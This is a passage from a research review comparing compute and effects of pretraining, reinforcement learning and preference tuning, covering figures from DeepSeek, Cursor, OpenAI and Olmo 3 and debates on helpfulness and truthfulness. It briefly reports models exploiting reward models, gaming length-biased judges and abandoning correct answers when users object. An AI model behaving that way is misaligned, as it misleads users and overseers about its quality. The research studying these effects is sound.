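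Epoch AI's joint article estimates that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used one-fifth as much compute as pretraining. That would be more than 500,000 GPU-hours, five times the number DeepSeek reported, so 3.75% of pretraining compute is the better estimate.

By December 2025, DeepSeek was spending far more on post-training. It attributed part of the gap between open and closed models to underinvestment in this stage, and gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek trained specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search, each with its own large reinforcement learning run. It then trained a single model on the specialists' answers, followed by thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on all the tasks together.

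Cursor's disclosure is the most striking but the least detailed. The company made Composer 1.5 by scaling reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, and its post-training used at least as much compute as pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning for Composer 1 had already used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining. The announcement doesn't name the base model or give compute in FLOP or GPU-hours, so outsiders can't tell whether the post-training was unusually large or the pretraining unusually small.

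| Model | Compared with pretraining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% of GPU-hours | all post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of GPU-hours | reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | more than 10% of cost | all post-training |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 100% of compute | all post-training |

Cursor's later models start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes further pretraining on a code-heavy mix, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. For the next version, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* cites Cursor's statement that 85% of the compute budget went to extra training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original pretraining, Cursor's share was almost six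 times as large. The 85% may include further pretraining, so it isn't a figure for reinforcement learning alone.

A developer that adapts an existing model doesn't have to repeat the original pretraining, so reinforcement learning easily becomes its largest use of compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) is a small-scale example, with models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for further pretraining, SFT and preference tuning combined. Failed attempts took another 775 GPU-hours. Developers that pretrain from scratch have reported much lower shares for reinforcement learning, including DeepSeek's figure and 9% of GPU-hours for Olmo 3 Think.

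Cursor is now moving into that second group. In its post on Composer 2.5, Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The evidence on OpenAI is mainly outside estimates. Each whole-numbered GPT generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released that February.

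Post-training once took far less compute than pretraining. At a ratio of 1 to 100, tripling post-training adds 2% to the total compute, while tripling pretraining adds 198%. Epoch AI estimates that with the reasoning methods of late 2024, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. It also estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match the performance that had taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

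The saving explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, which take longer on a larger model because it generates answers more slowly. People also have to design the problems and test environments. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

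The supply of chips was probably another limit. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. The old trend implied a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, which would have occupied at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

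The research firm SemiAnalysis goes further, claiming that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, all of the improvement over 18 months came from post-training. OpenAI's reasoning models did improve sharply at first with little training compute. Epoch AI's joint article includes a guess that reasoning training for o1 took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and reports that scores on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Part of that gain came from letting o1 write longer answers.

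The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 covers only final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

Increasing post-training compute adds little to total training compute only while post-training is a small share of it. Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that the forecast could be wrong if developers ran short of good pretraining text or of environments for reinforcement learning.

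You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which held the record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities until November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. We can't judge the forecast from that score, because GPT-5 had already shown that a better model can use less compute.

Estimates of how fast reinforcement learning has grown are also uncertain. Khatri and colleagues cite announcements by OpenAI and xAI that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These growth rates don't give its share of total compute. Epoch AI's joint article estimates that compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. DeepSeek's disclosed share rose from 3.75% to above 10% in eleven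 months, which is much slower growth unless the later share was far above 10%.

### The S-shaped curve

How much further the share can grow depends on when reinforcement learning stops helping. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta or American universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of the problems, and measured how often the model solved those as training went on. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

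score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the method approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts with a score of 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, M is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. It scores 0.40 after 2,000 hours, 0.52 after 4,000, 0.58 after 8,000 and 0.59 after 16,000. The second 8,000 hours raise the score by less than 0.02.

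In the longest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the first 1,500, and predicted the next 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the score leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the kind of curve researchers use for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the run up to 45,000.

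These are good predictions, but "early training" here means about the first third or half of a run, and a score is easier to predict once the curve has begun to flatten. The ranking of methods in the first few thousand hours can be misleading. Small batches, for example, looked better at first and then fell behind.

Methods have different performance ceilings partly because some lose or distort what the model could learn from its answers. One program usually generates the answers and another updates the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The size of each update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors can distort what the model learns. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

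The rule for updating the model also mattered. A popular method called DAPO stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, limits the weight of such tokens but continues to learn from them, and reached a clearly higher ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average the loss, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

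The differences were smaller when Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe. Undoing any single choice usually left the ceiling about the same but made training less efficient. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so differences that small between methods are weak evidence that one has a higher ceiling.

Longer answers and larger models also raised the highest score that training could reach. Raising the limit on generation from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a better final score. The larger Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Rush reports that at Cursor, a lower pretraining loss led to better performance after reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning compute therefore can't fully replace a better base model.

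Tan and colleagues found a different curve when they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The failure rate fell as a power law in compute, a curve with no ceiling below a perfect score. Larger models improved faster, but the advantage of size began to level off beyond 32 billion parameters.

The two results probably describe different parts of training. Tan and colleagues observed their straight line while scores were rising rapidly, whereas the longest runs by Khatri and colleagues continued until scores flattened. The longer runs are better evidence of how much compute reinforcement learning can benefit from. Both studies mainly concern mathematics. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely improved code or science scores and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

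Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning already gives poor returns on compute. As Epoch AI summarizes his argument, reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. Epoch AI replies that little data exists on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

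### Preference tuning inside large runs

Judging by public records, preference tuning has not grown along with the rest of post-training. For R1, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs, fewer than Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. It trained a second reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

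The last reinforcement learning stage for R1 had 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400, because longer training with them led the model to exploit the reward model. At 512 answers a step, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 answers, compared with InstructGPT's 256,000. Some of R1's 205,000 were answers to checkable problems.

Each R1 answer took more compute to produce and score than an InstructGPT answer, because it could be more than 30 times as long and R1's reward model had the same architecture as R1 itself. Even so, if the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the 400 steps took roughly 0.03% of V3's pretraining FLOP. The equivalent share for InstructGPT was up to 0.3%. The share appears to have fallen, mainly because pretraining grew.

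Newer models make such a calculation harder. DeepSeek-V3.2 combined reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning, partly to keep the model from forgetting one skill while learning another. Rules scored the checkable tasks. For general requests, a language model judged each answer against a rubric written for that prompt.

For its next generation of models, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that judges answers itself, reasoning in writing about how well they meet a rubric. DeepSeek trained the model to judge and to answer together, using reinforcement learning for both. It reports that this approach needed only a small, varied set of human annotations.

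This kind of judging saves on human labels but needs more compute. An ordinary reward model processes an answer in one pass, while a judge that reasons also generates text one token at a time. If the judge has as many parameters as the reward model and generates as many tokens as it processes as input, scoring takes twice the FLOP and much more than twice the time. Checking answers by rule needs almost no compute by comparison. In one 150-step stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, all the reward calculations together took about 11 seconds.

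Rubrics can still make training cheaper if they give better feedback. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a web research model trained with rubrics built from the evidence a good answer should contain. The whole project cost about $1,700, including 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, while an earlier recipe, DR Tulu, cost more than $30,000. The new recipe reached competitive results in 140 training steps instead of 1,900, though differences in hardware and search speed also affect the cost comparison.

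The boundary between preference tuning and other reinforcement learning now depends on what a rubric contains. One rubric can include both a criterion that is close to checkable, such as "the answer gives the correct date", and a preference, such as "the tone suits a worried customer". The combined score updates the model in one step, so the GPU-hours for that step can only be divided between the two kinds of training by an arbitrary rule.

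## How much of a model's helpfulness comes from each stage?

Preference tuning has a large effect on whether people like a model's answers, but a much smaller one on the model's knowledge. Researchers measure the first effect mainly by having people compare answers, and the second with exams that have an answer key. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has also raised exam scores, especially in mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

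### What InstructGPT's labelers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, all with the same pretraining. Labelers liked the base model least. They liked it better with a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions, preferred the SFT version to both, and liked the RLHF version best. In direct comparisons, the RLHF version beat the base model 85% of the time (±3 points) and the prompted base model 71% of the time (±4 points).

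To find a good prompt for GPT-3, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before an instruction, and the team used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 without the prompt corresponds to a score difference of 1.73, and its 71% win rate against the prompted version corresponds to 0.90. By that measure, the prompt closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without changing any parameters.

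Labelers preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI had pretrained both sizes on 300 billion tokens, so GPT-3 took about 130 times as much compute to pretrain. On this measure of helpfulness, tuning was worth more than a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. But a model could often please labelers without much factual knowledge, because about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. The labelers' preference therefore doesn't show that the small model knew as much as GPT-3.

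Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which probably favored the tuned models. But the results barely changed when the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Labelers who had produced none of the training data also had similar preferences. The result is therefore fairly robust, but it still reflects paid labelers' judgments of responses to other people's requests.

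For helpfulness, how closely the examples resembled real requests mattered more than how many there were. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections that turn research datasets into instructions. Each of these models trained on about a million examples and the SFT model on 13,000 demonstrations, yet the SFT model won 70–73% of comparisons against them. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification, but customers seldom requested such tasks.

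### What exams show

Pretraining supplied nearly all of GPT-4's ability on multiple-choice exam questions. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI compared the model's scores on the multiple-choice sections of a collection of exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. But multiple-choice questions miss much of what tuning contributes, because a base model only has to continue the text with a letter and doesn't have to work out what kind of response a user wants.

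Preference tuning can also reduce ability. When Anthropic tuned models of many sizes in 2022, the small ones got worse at standard language benchmarks. The 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on tests without worked examples in the prompt, and did about as well as before on tests with them. But the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got worse at reading and translation when OpenAI left pretraining text out of RLHF. The two companies used different data and tests, so it is unclear why their results differ.

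### Gains at each stage of Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 after every stage, which makes it possible to see where particular gains came from. These are scores for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| MATH (easier competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
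| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, judged by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO brought the largest gain in chat, and reinforcement learning the largest in competition mathematics. Scores on the two tests of factual knowledge, MMLU and PopQA, changed by less than 5 points at each stage. Reinforcement learning also reversed some of DPO's gain in chat. In the Think version, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 69.1 to 78.6, and 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning brought it back down to 69.1. Over those steps, the score for following precise instructions rose from 34.4 to 68.1.

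Olmo 3's gains in mathematics and programming after DPO suggest that preference tuning teaches more than tone. Part of the explanation is that many of the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B, a strong model from another developer, so Olmo 3 could benefit from that model's training. Preference tuning also tends to make answers longer, and writing out more steps helps with mathematics. Tülu 3 8B also scored about 6 points higher on average after preference tuning.

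To separate the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with each of them alone and with both. The averages cover ten tests:

| Training after SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, close to the sum of their separate gains, so neither stage made the other redundant for this model. The scores come from a single evaluation run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

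In tests on delta learning pairs, the best amount of preference data also varied by ability. Scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while scores on competition mathematics were still improving.

Mid-training makes it harder to divide the credit between pretraining and post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter base model, it raised the average mathematics score from 48.4 to 69.7 and the programming score from 29.8 to 39.7. It did this with less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining. Other developers might save the instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training text for SFT, so whether those gains count towards pretraining depends partly on where a developer draws the line. (The base-model scores aren't comparable with those in the tables above, because the tests use different prompts.)

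### How longer answers inflate preference scores

A judge that favors long answers can make a model look more helpful than it is. Suppose an answer's score rises by 0.2 for every extra 100 tokens, regardless of content. If two answers are equally good but one is 300 tokens longer, the longer one scores 0.6 higher and wins 65% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. A model tuned on such comparisons learns to write longer answers. If the final evaluation uses a judge with the same bias, the model's win rate rises even if its answers are no better otherwise.

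This bias was strong in the preference data for Olmo 3. Before filtering, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT. The delta learning pairs, which used no judge, had the same problem because the larger Qwen model wrote more than the smaller one. In a fifth of them, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer.

In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues replaced RLHF's reward model with a reward for response length alone and found that this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT in their experiments. Length may therefore account for part of other win rates from that period, such as InstructGPT's 85%, which was not adjusted for length.

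The AlpacaEval scores for Olmo 3 include a correction for length, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the other model's. DPO's gain of 27.5 points is therefore unlikely to come from length alone, although the correction doesn't remove other superficial advantages, such as lists and headings.

When Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, the resulting model scored lower in mathematics, which shows that longer answers aren't always worse. But their own testers almost always liked this model better.

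### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 when they introduced LIMA, a Llama model with 65 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference tuning. Human judges rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

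Later that year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL, a prompt that makes a base model respond much like a chatbot without further training. The prompt contains general instructions and a few sample answers in the right style. Neither team defined "knowledge" precisely, but both inferred that it was already in the model because so little was needed to bring it out.

The tests behind these claims consisted mostly of open-ended requests, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with definite answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples for mathematics, programming, precise instructions and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy followed a power law:

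accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

The value of b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.58. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this growth must eventually stop, but it held through the several thousand examples available for most tasks.

GPT-4o sorted Llama 3 8B's mistakes by type. About 100 fine-tuning examples were enough to fix most of the formatting errors that tuning could fix, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

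The researchers also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA version was right 14.7% of the time and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the answers, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. GPT-4o did favor the more accurate model on questions with several steps, but such ratings can fail to reflect a threefold difference in accuracy, and the original case for the hypothesis depended heavily on them.

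Raghavendra and colleagues in effect treat knowledge as accuracy on a benchmark. They argue that if more examples keep raising accuracy, pretraining cannot have supplied everything. But they acknowledge that the extra examples might instead teach a model to use what it already has, and one of their results suggests this. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the pretraining data ended. Llama 3 8B answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After tuning on reasoning examples that contained no information about the events, it answered 32% correctly. The tuning can't have taught the model the answers, so it must have helped it use related knowledge or guess better.

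### Separating style from reasoning

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which knowledge is superficial if changing only the model's last layer can reproduce it. That layer produces the next-token probabilities, so changing it can make a response more likely to open with "To" than with a heading, but it can't change how the earlier layers process the question.

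The researchers took the base version of Llama 2, froze everything except the last layer, and trained that layer to match the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat. Llama 2 Chat had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so this experiment tests preference tuning more directly than LIMA does. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Version | School mathematics | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
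|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.6% | 80% |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 17.7% | 5% |
| Base model tuned on LIMA's examples | 11.4% | 82% |
| Base model with a new last layer | 22.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 32.4% | 0% |

On average across this model and the 7-billion-parameter one, the new layer recovered 58% of the improvement in mathematics and all of the improvement in safety. Training on LIMA's examples left the model as unsafe as before, which shows that a model trained on a small dataset learns only the kinds of behavior in that dataset.

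On one bakery problem, the base model added up three prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen the customer bought. With the new last layer, the model worked through the problem in order and correctly found that the three items cost $204, $160 and $330, but it gave the total as $894 instead of $694. Llama 2 Chat gave the right total. Training the new layer got the model to lay out the steps, which fixed most of the answer, but did not get it to add reliably.

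The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer. The new layer removed nearly all of that difference but was less effective later in the answer. A few opening words can commit a model to a careful solution, which may explain why prompts such as URIAL work as well as they do.

### Measuring knowledge in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to the last layer. They ask how much information someone would have to add to a model to reach a given score:

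task complexity = length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra parameters. In this form, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. A pretrained model contains a lot of information about a task if it makes the program much shorter.

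Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. With a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of a set of school mathematics problems. Without help, the base models in the study solved 2.6% to 29.6%. At InstructGPT's level of agreement, about 12,000 preference labels would carry 4,358 bits. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

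The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. No program they tried got an untrained version of Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on the mathematics problems. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no further difference. This suggests that pretraining makes a high score possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

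Post-training also raised the highest scores. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, went from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following precise instructions. Some of this improvement may be specific to the tests, because the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training examples for these two tasks. Some of Olmo 3's improvement may also come from mid-training, because most of the study's pretrained checkpoints were saved before that stage.

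This definition addresses the objection about accuracy. If the score rises slowly with more examples, the top score needs a longer program, but a short program can still achieve most of it. The definition also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because it requires only that a short program exists, not counting the work of finding it. A developer may have to pay for many experiments to find a 500-byte prompt.

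More fine-tuning examples continue to improve reasoning after style has stopped changing, so the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style is wrong in its original form. A weaker claim fits the evidence better, namely that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs for many tasks, and a small amount of further information makes a large part of it usable. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that when they fine-tuned several models on the same data, the better base models stayed ahead throughout.

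### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same dispute exists over reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve, without adding new ones. Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

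pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model can improve at k = 1, where it gets one attempt per problem, and get worse at large k. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Reinforcement learning might then raise the success rate to 90% on one and lower it to zero on the other. The average chance of solving a problem in a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50%.

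Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was given 128 attempts per problem, and the share it solved was about 9 percentage points higher than that of the same model after reinforcement learning.

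A model with enough attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. The results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess is much less likely because an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

They also found that the base model would have been likely to write the solutions that the trained model produced. This is weaker evidence because it covers only two competition problems. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning raised scores at every number of attempts, so a model can gain abilities after pretraining if its training data contains them.

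Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a fall in pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. In typical training, the model attempts each problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems.

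In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained 20 times over the same mathematics problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass, its average single-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before.

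The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. On difficult benchmarks, this raised pass@256 above the base model's. With no successful attempts to reinforce, the training could only make the failed answers less likely, which made other answers more likely. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning does not necessarily cause the decline at large k.

Tests with a limited number of attempts can't distinguish a very rare ability from a missing one. If a model solves new problems after training, the base model may already have been able to solve them occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training raised its success rate from 0.1% to 2%, the problem would probably move from "unsolvable" to "solvable", even though the model had gained no qualitatively new ability.

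Other studies of the models' internals have had mixed results. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that training mostly strengthens reasoning patterns that were already dominant in the earliest training steps. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes the model's choice of output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, though most of the features it studied were already in the base model and only grew stronger.

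*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem in about 0.6% of attempts. Raising the success rate for each step to 95% raises the overall rate to about 60%. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since each step was an existing skill but a user would reasonably describe the result as a new ability.

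There is much less evidence about preference tuning. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO on delta learning pairs improved Olmo 3's results on competition mathematics at every number of attempts they tried, up to 32, and concluded that it extended what the model could solve. Reinforcement learning directly on the Olmo 3 base model also improved pass@32. But in experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up, so these gains could still reverse beyond 32 attempts.

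## How much of a model's honesty comes from each stage?

Preference tuning usually makes a model's answers more truthful but tends to make its confidence less reliable. With some kinds of data, it also makes the model more likely to drop a correct answer when a user objects. Pretraining supplies nearly all the facts, along with a fairly accurate measure of which ones are doubtful. Whether the model's answers reflect that knowledge depends mainly on post-training. Most of the evidence concerns truthfulness, which is easier to measure than honesty.

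### Invented facts

Labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's, on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarizing an article. But the SFT version of GPT-3 made things up even less often than InstructGPT, so RLHF reversed part of the gain from SFT. Answer length may explain some of this difference. In a different test, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model wrote very short answers, which leave less room for invention.

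TruthfulQA tests for a different kind of falsehood, with 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports that larger versions of GPT-3 repeated more of these misconceptions, perhaps because they had learned their training text better. Much larger models have since reversed that trend.

An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative, so the test also measures how many answers are both truthful and informative. The table gives automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. In the last two columns, the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

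| Version | True | True and informative | True, with the instruction | True and informative, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 57.0% | 22.6% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 66.5% | 25.7% |
| RLHF without pretraining text | 75.5% | 75.2% | 87.9% | 38.2% |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 71.2% | 68.9% | 81.5% | 49.4% |

Without the instruction, RLHF appears to have roughly tripled the share of true and informative answers, while SFT barely changed it. Human raters saw much less improvement, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "small but significant". The best InstructGPT model gave true and informative answers only about 29% of the time, or 38% in a separate human check on a random sample of the questions.

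The automatic judge was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human ratings of earlier models' answers. It had agreed with people 90–96% of the time on answers from models outside its training data, but InstructGPT's long answers full of caveats were a new style. In the judge's training data, caveats tended to appear in truthful answers. When asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, InstructGPT replied that this was difficult to say because it depended on population, economic resources and research funding. Those factors don't make the winners hard to count, so a strict human rater would mark the answer false. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

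The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size in the human ratings, which may have been because pretraining text was mixed into RLHF. In the automatic scores, the small model gave true and informative answers 52% of the time without that text and 29% with it, although these scores come from the same unreliable judge. Mixing in the text preserved reading and translation skills, but it may also have preserved the model's tendency to repeat misconceptions.

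When instructed to be cautious, the model tuned without pretraining text gave true but uninformative answers about half the time. GPT-3 did so about a third of the time and made many more false statements. Preference tuning therefore made the model more cautious when asked to be, which is useful even if the tuning added no knowledge.

Results from later models also suggest that much of the improvement on TruthfulQA comes from using existing knowledge differently. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and that most of the improvement came after RLHF. Chen and colleagues also ran their last-layer experiment with Llama 2 on TruthfulQA. These are the shares of true and informative answers:

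| Version | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34% | 23% |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 41% | 50% |
| Base model with a new last layer | 66% | 55% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 68% | 71% |

Across the two sizes, the new layer recovered 78% of the improvement, so the base model must already have held most of the information it needed to avoid these falsehoods.

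### Rewarding accuracy directly

Ordinary preference judgements penalize a factual error only when the judge notices it. *Human feedback is not gold standard* reports that overall preference scores under-represent factual errors, and that raters notice fewer errors in assertive answers. It also offers preliminary evidence that training on such feedback makes a model more assertive. Checking facts takes much longer than choosing a favorite answer. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one short biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

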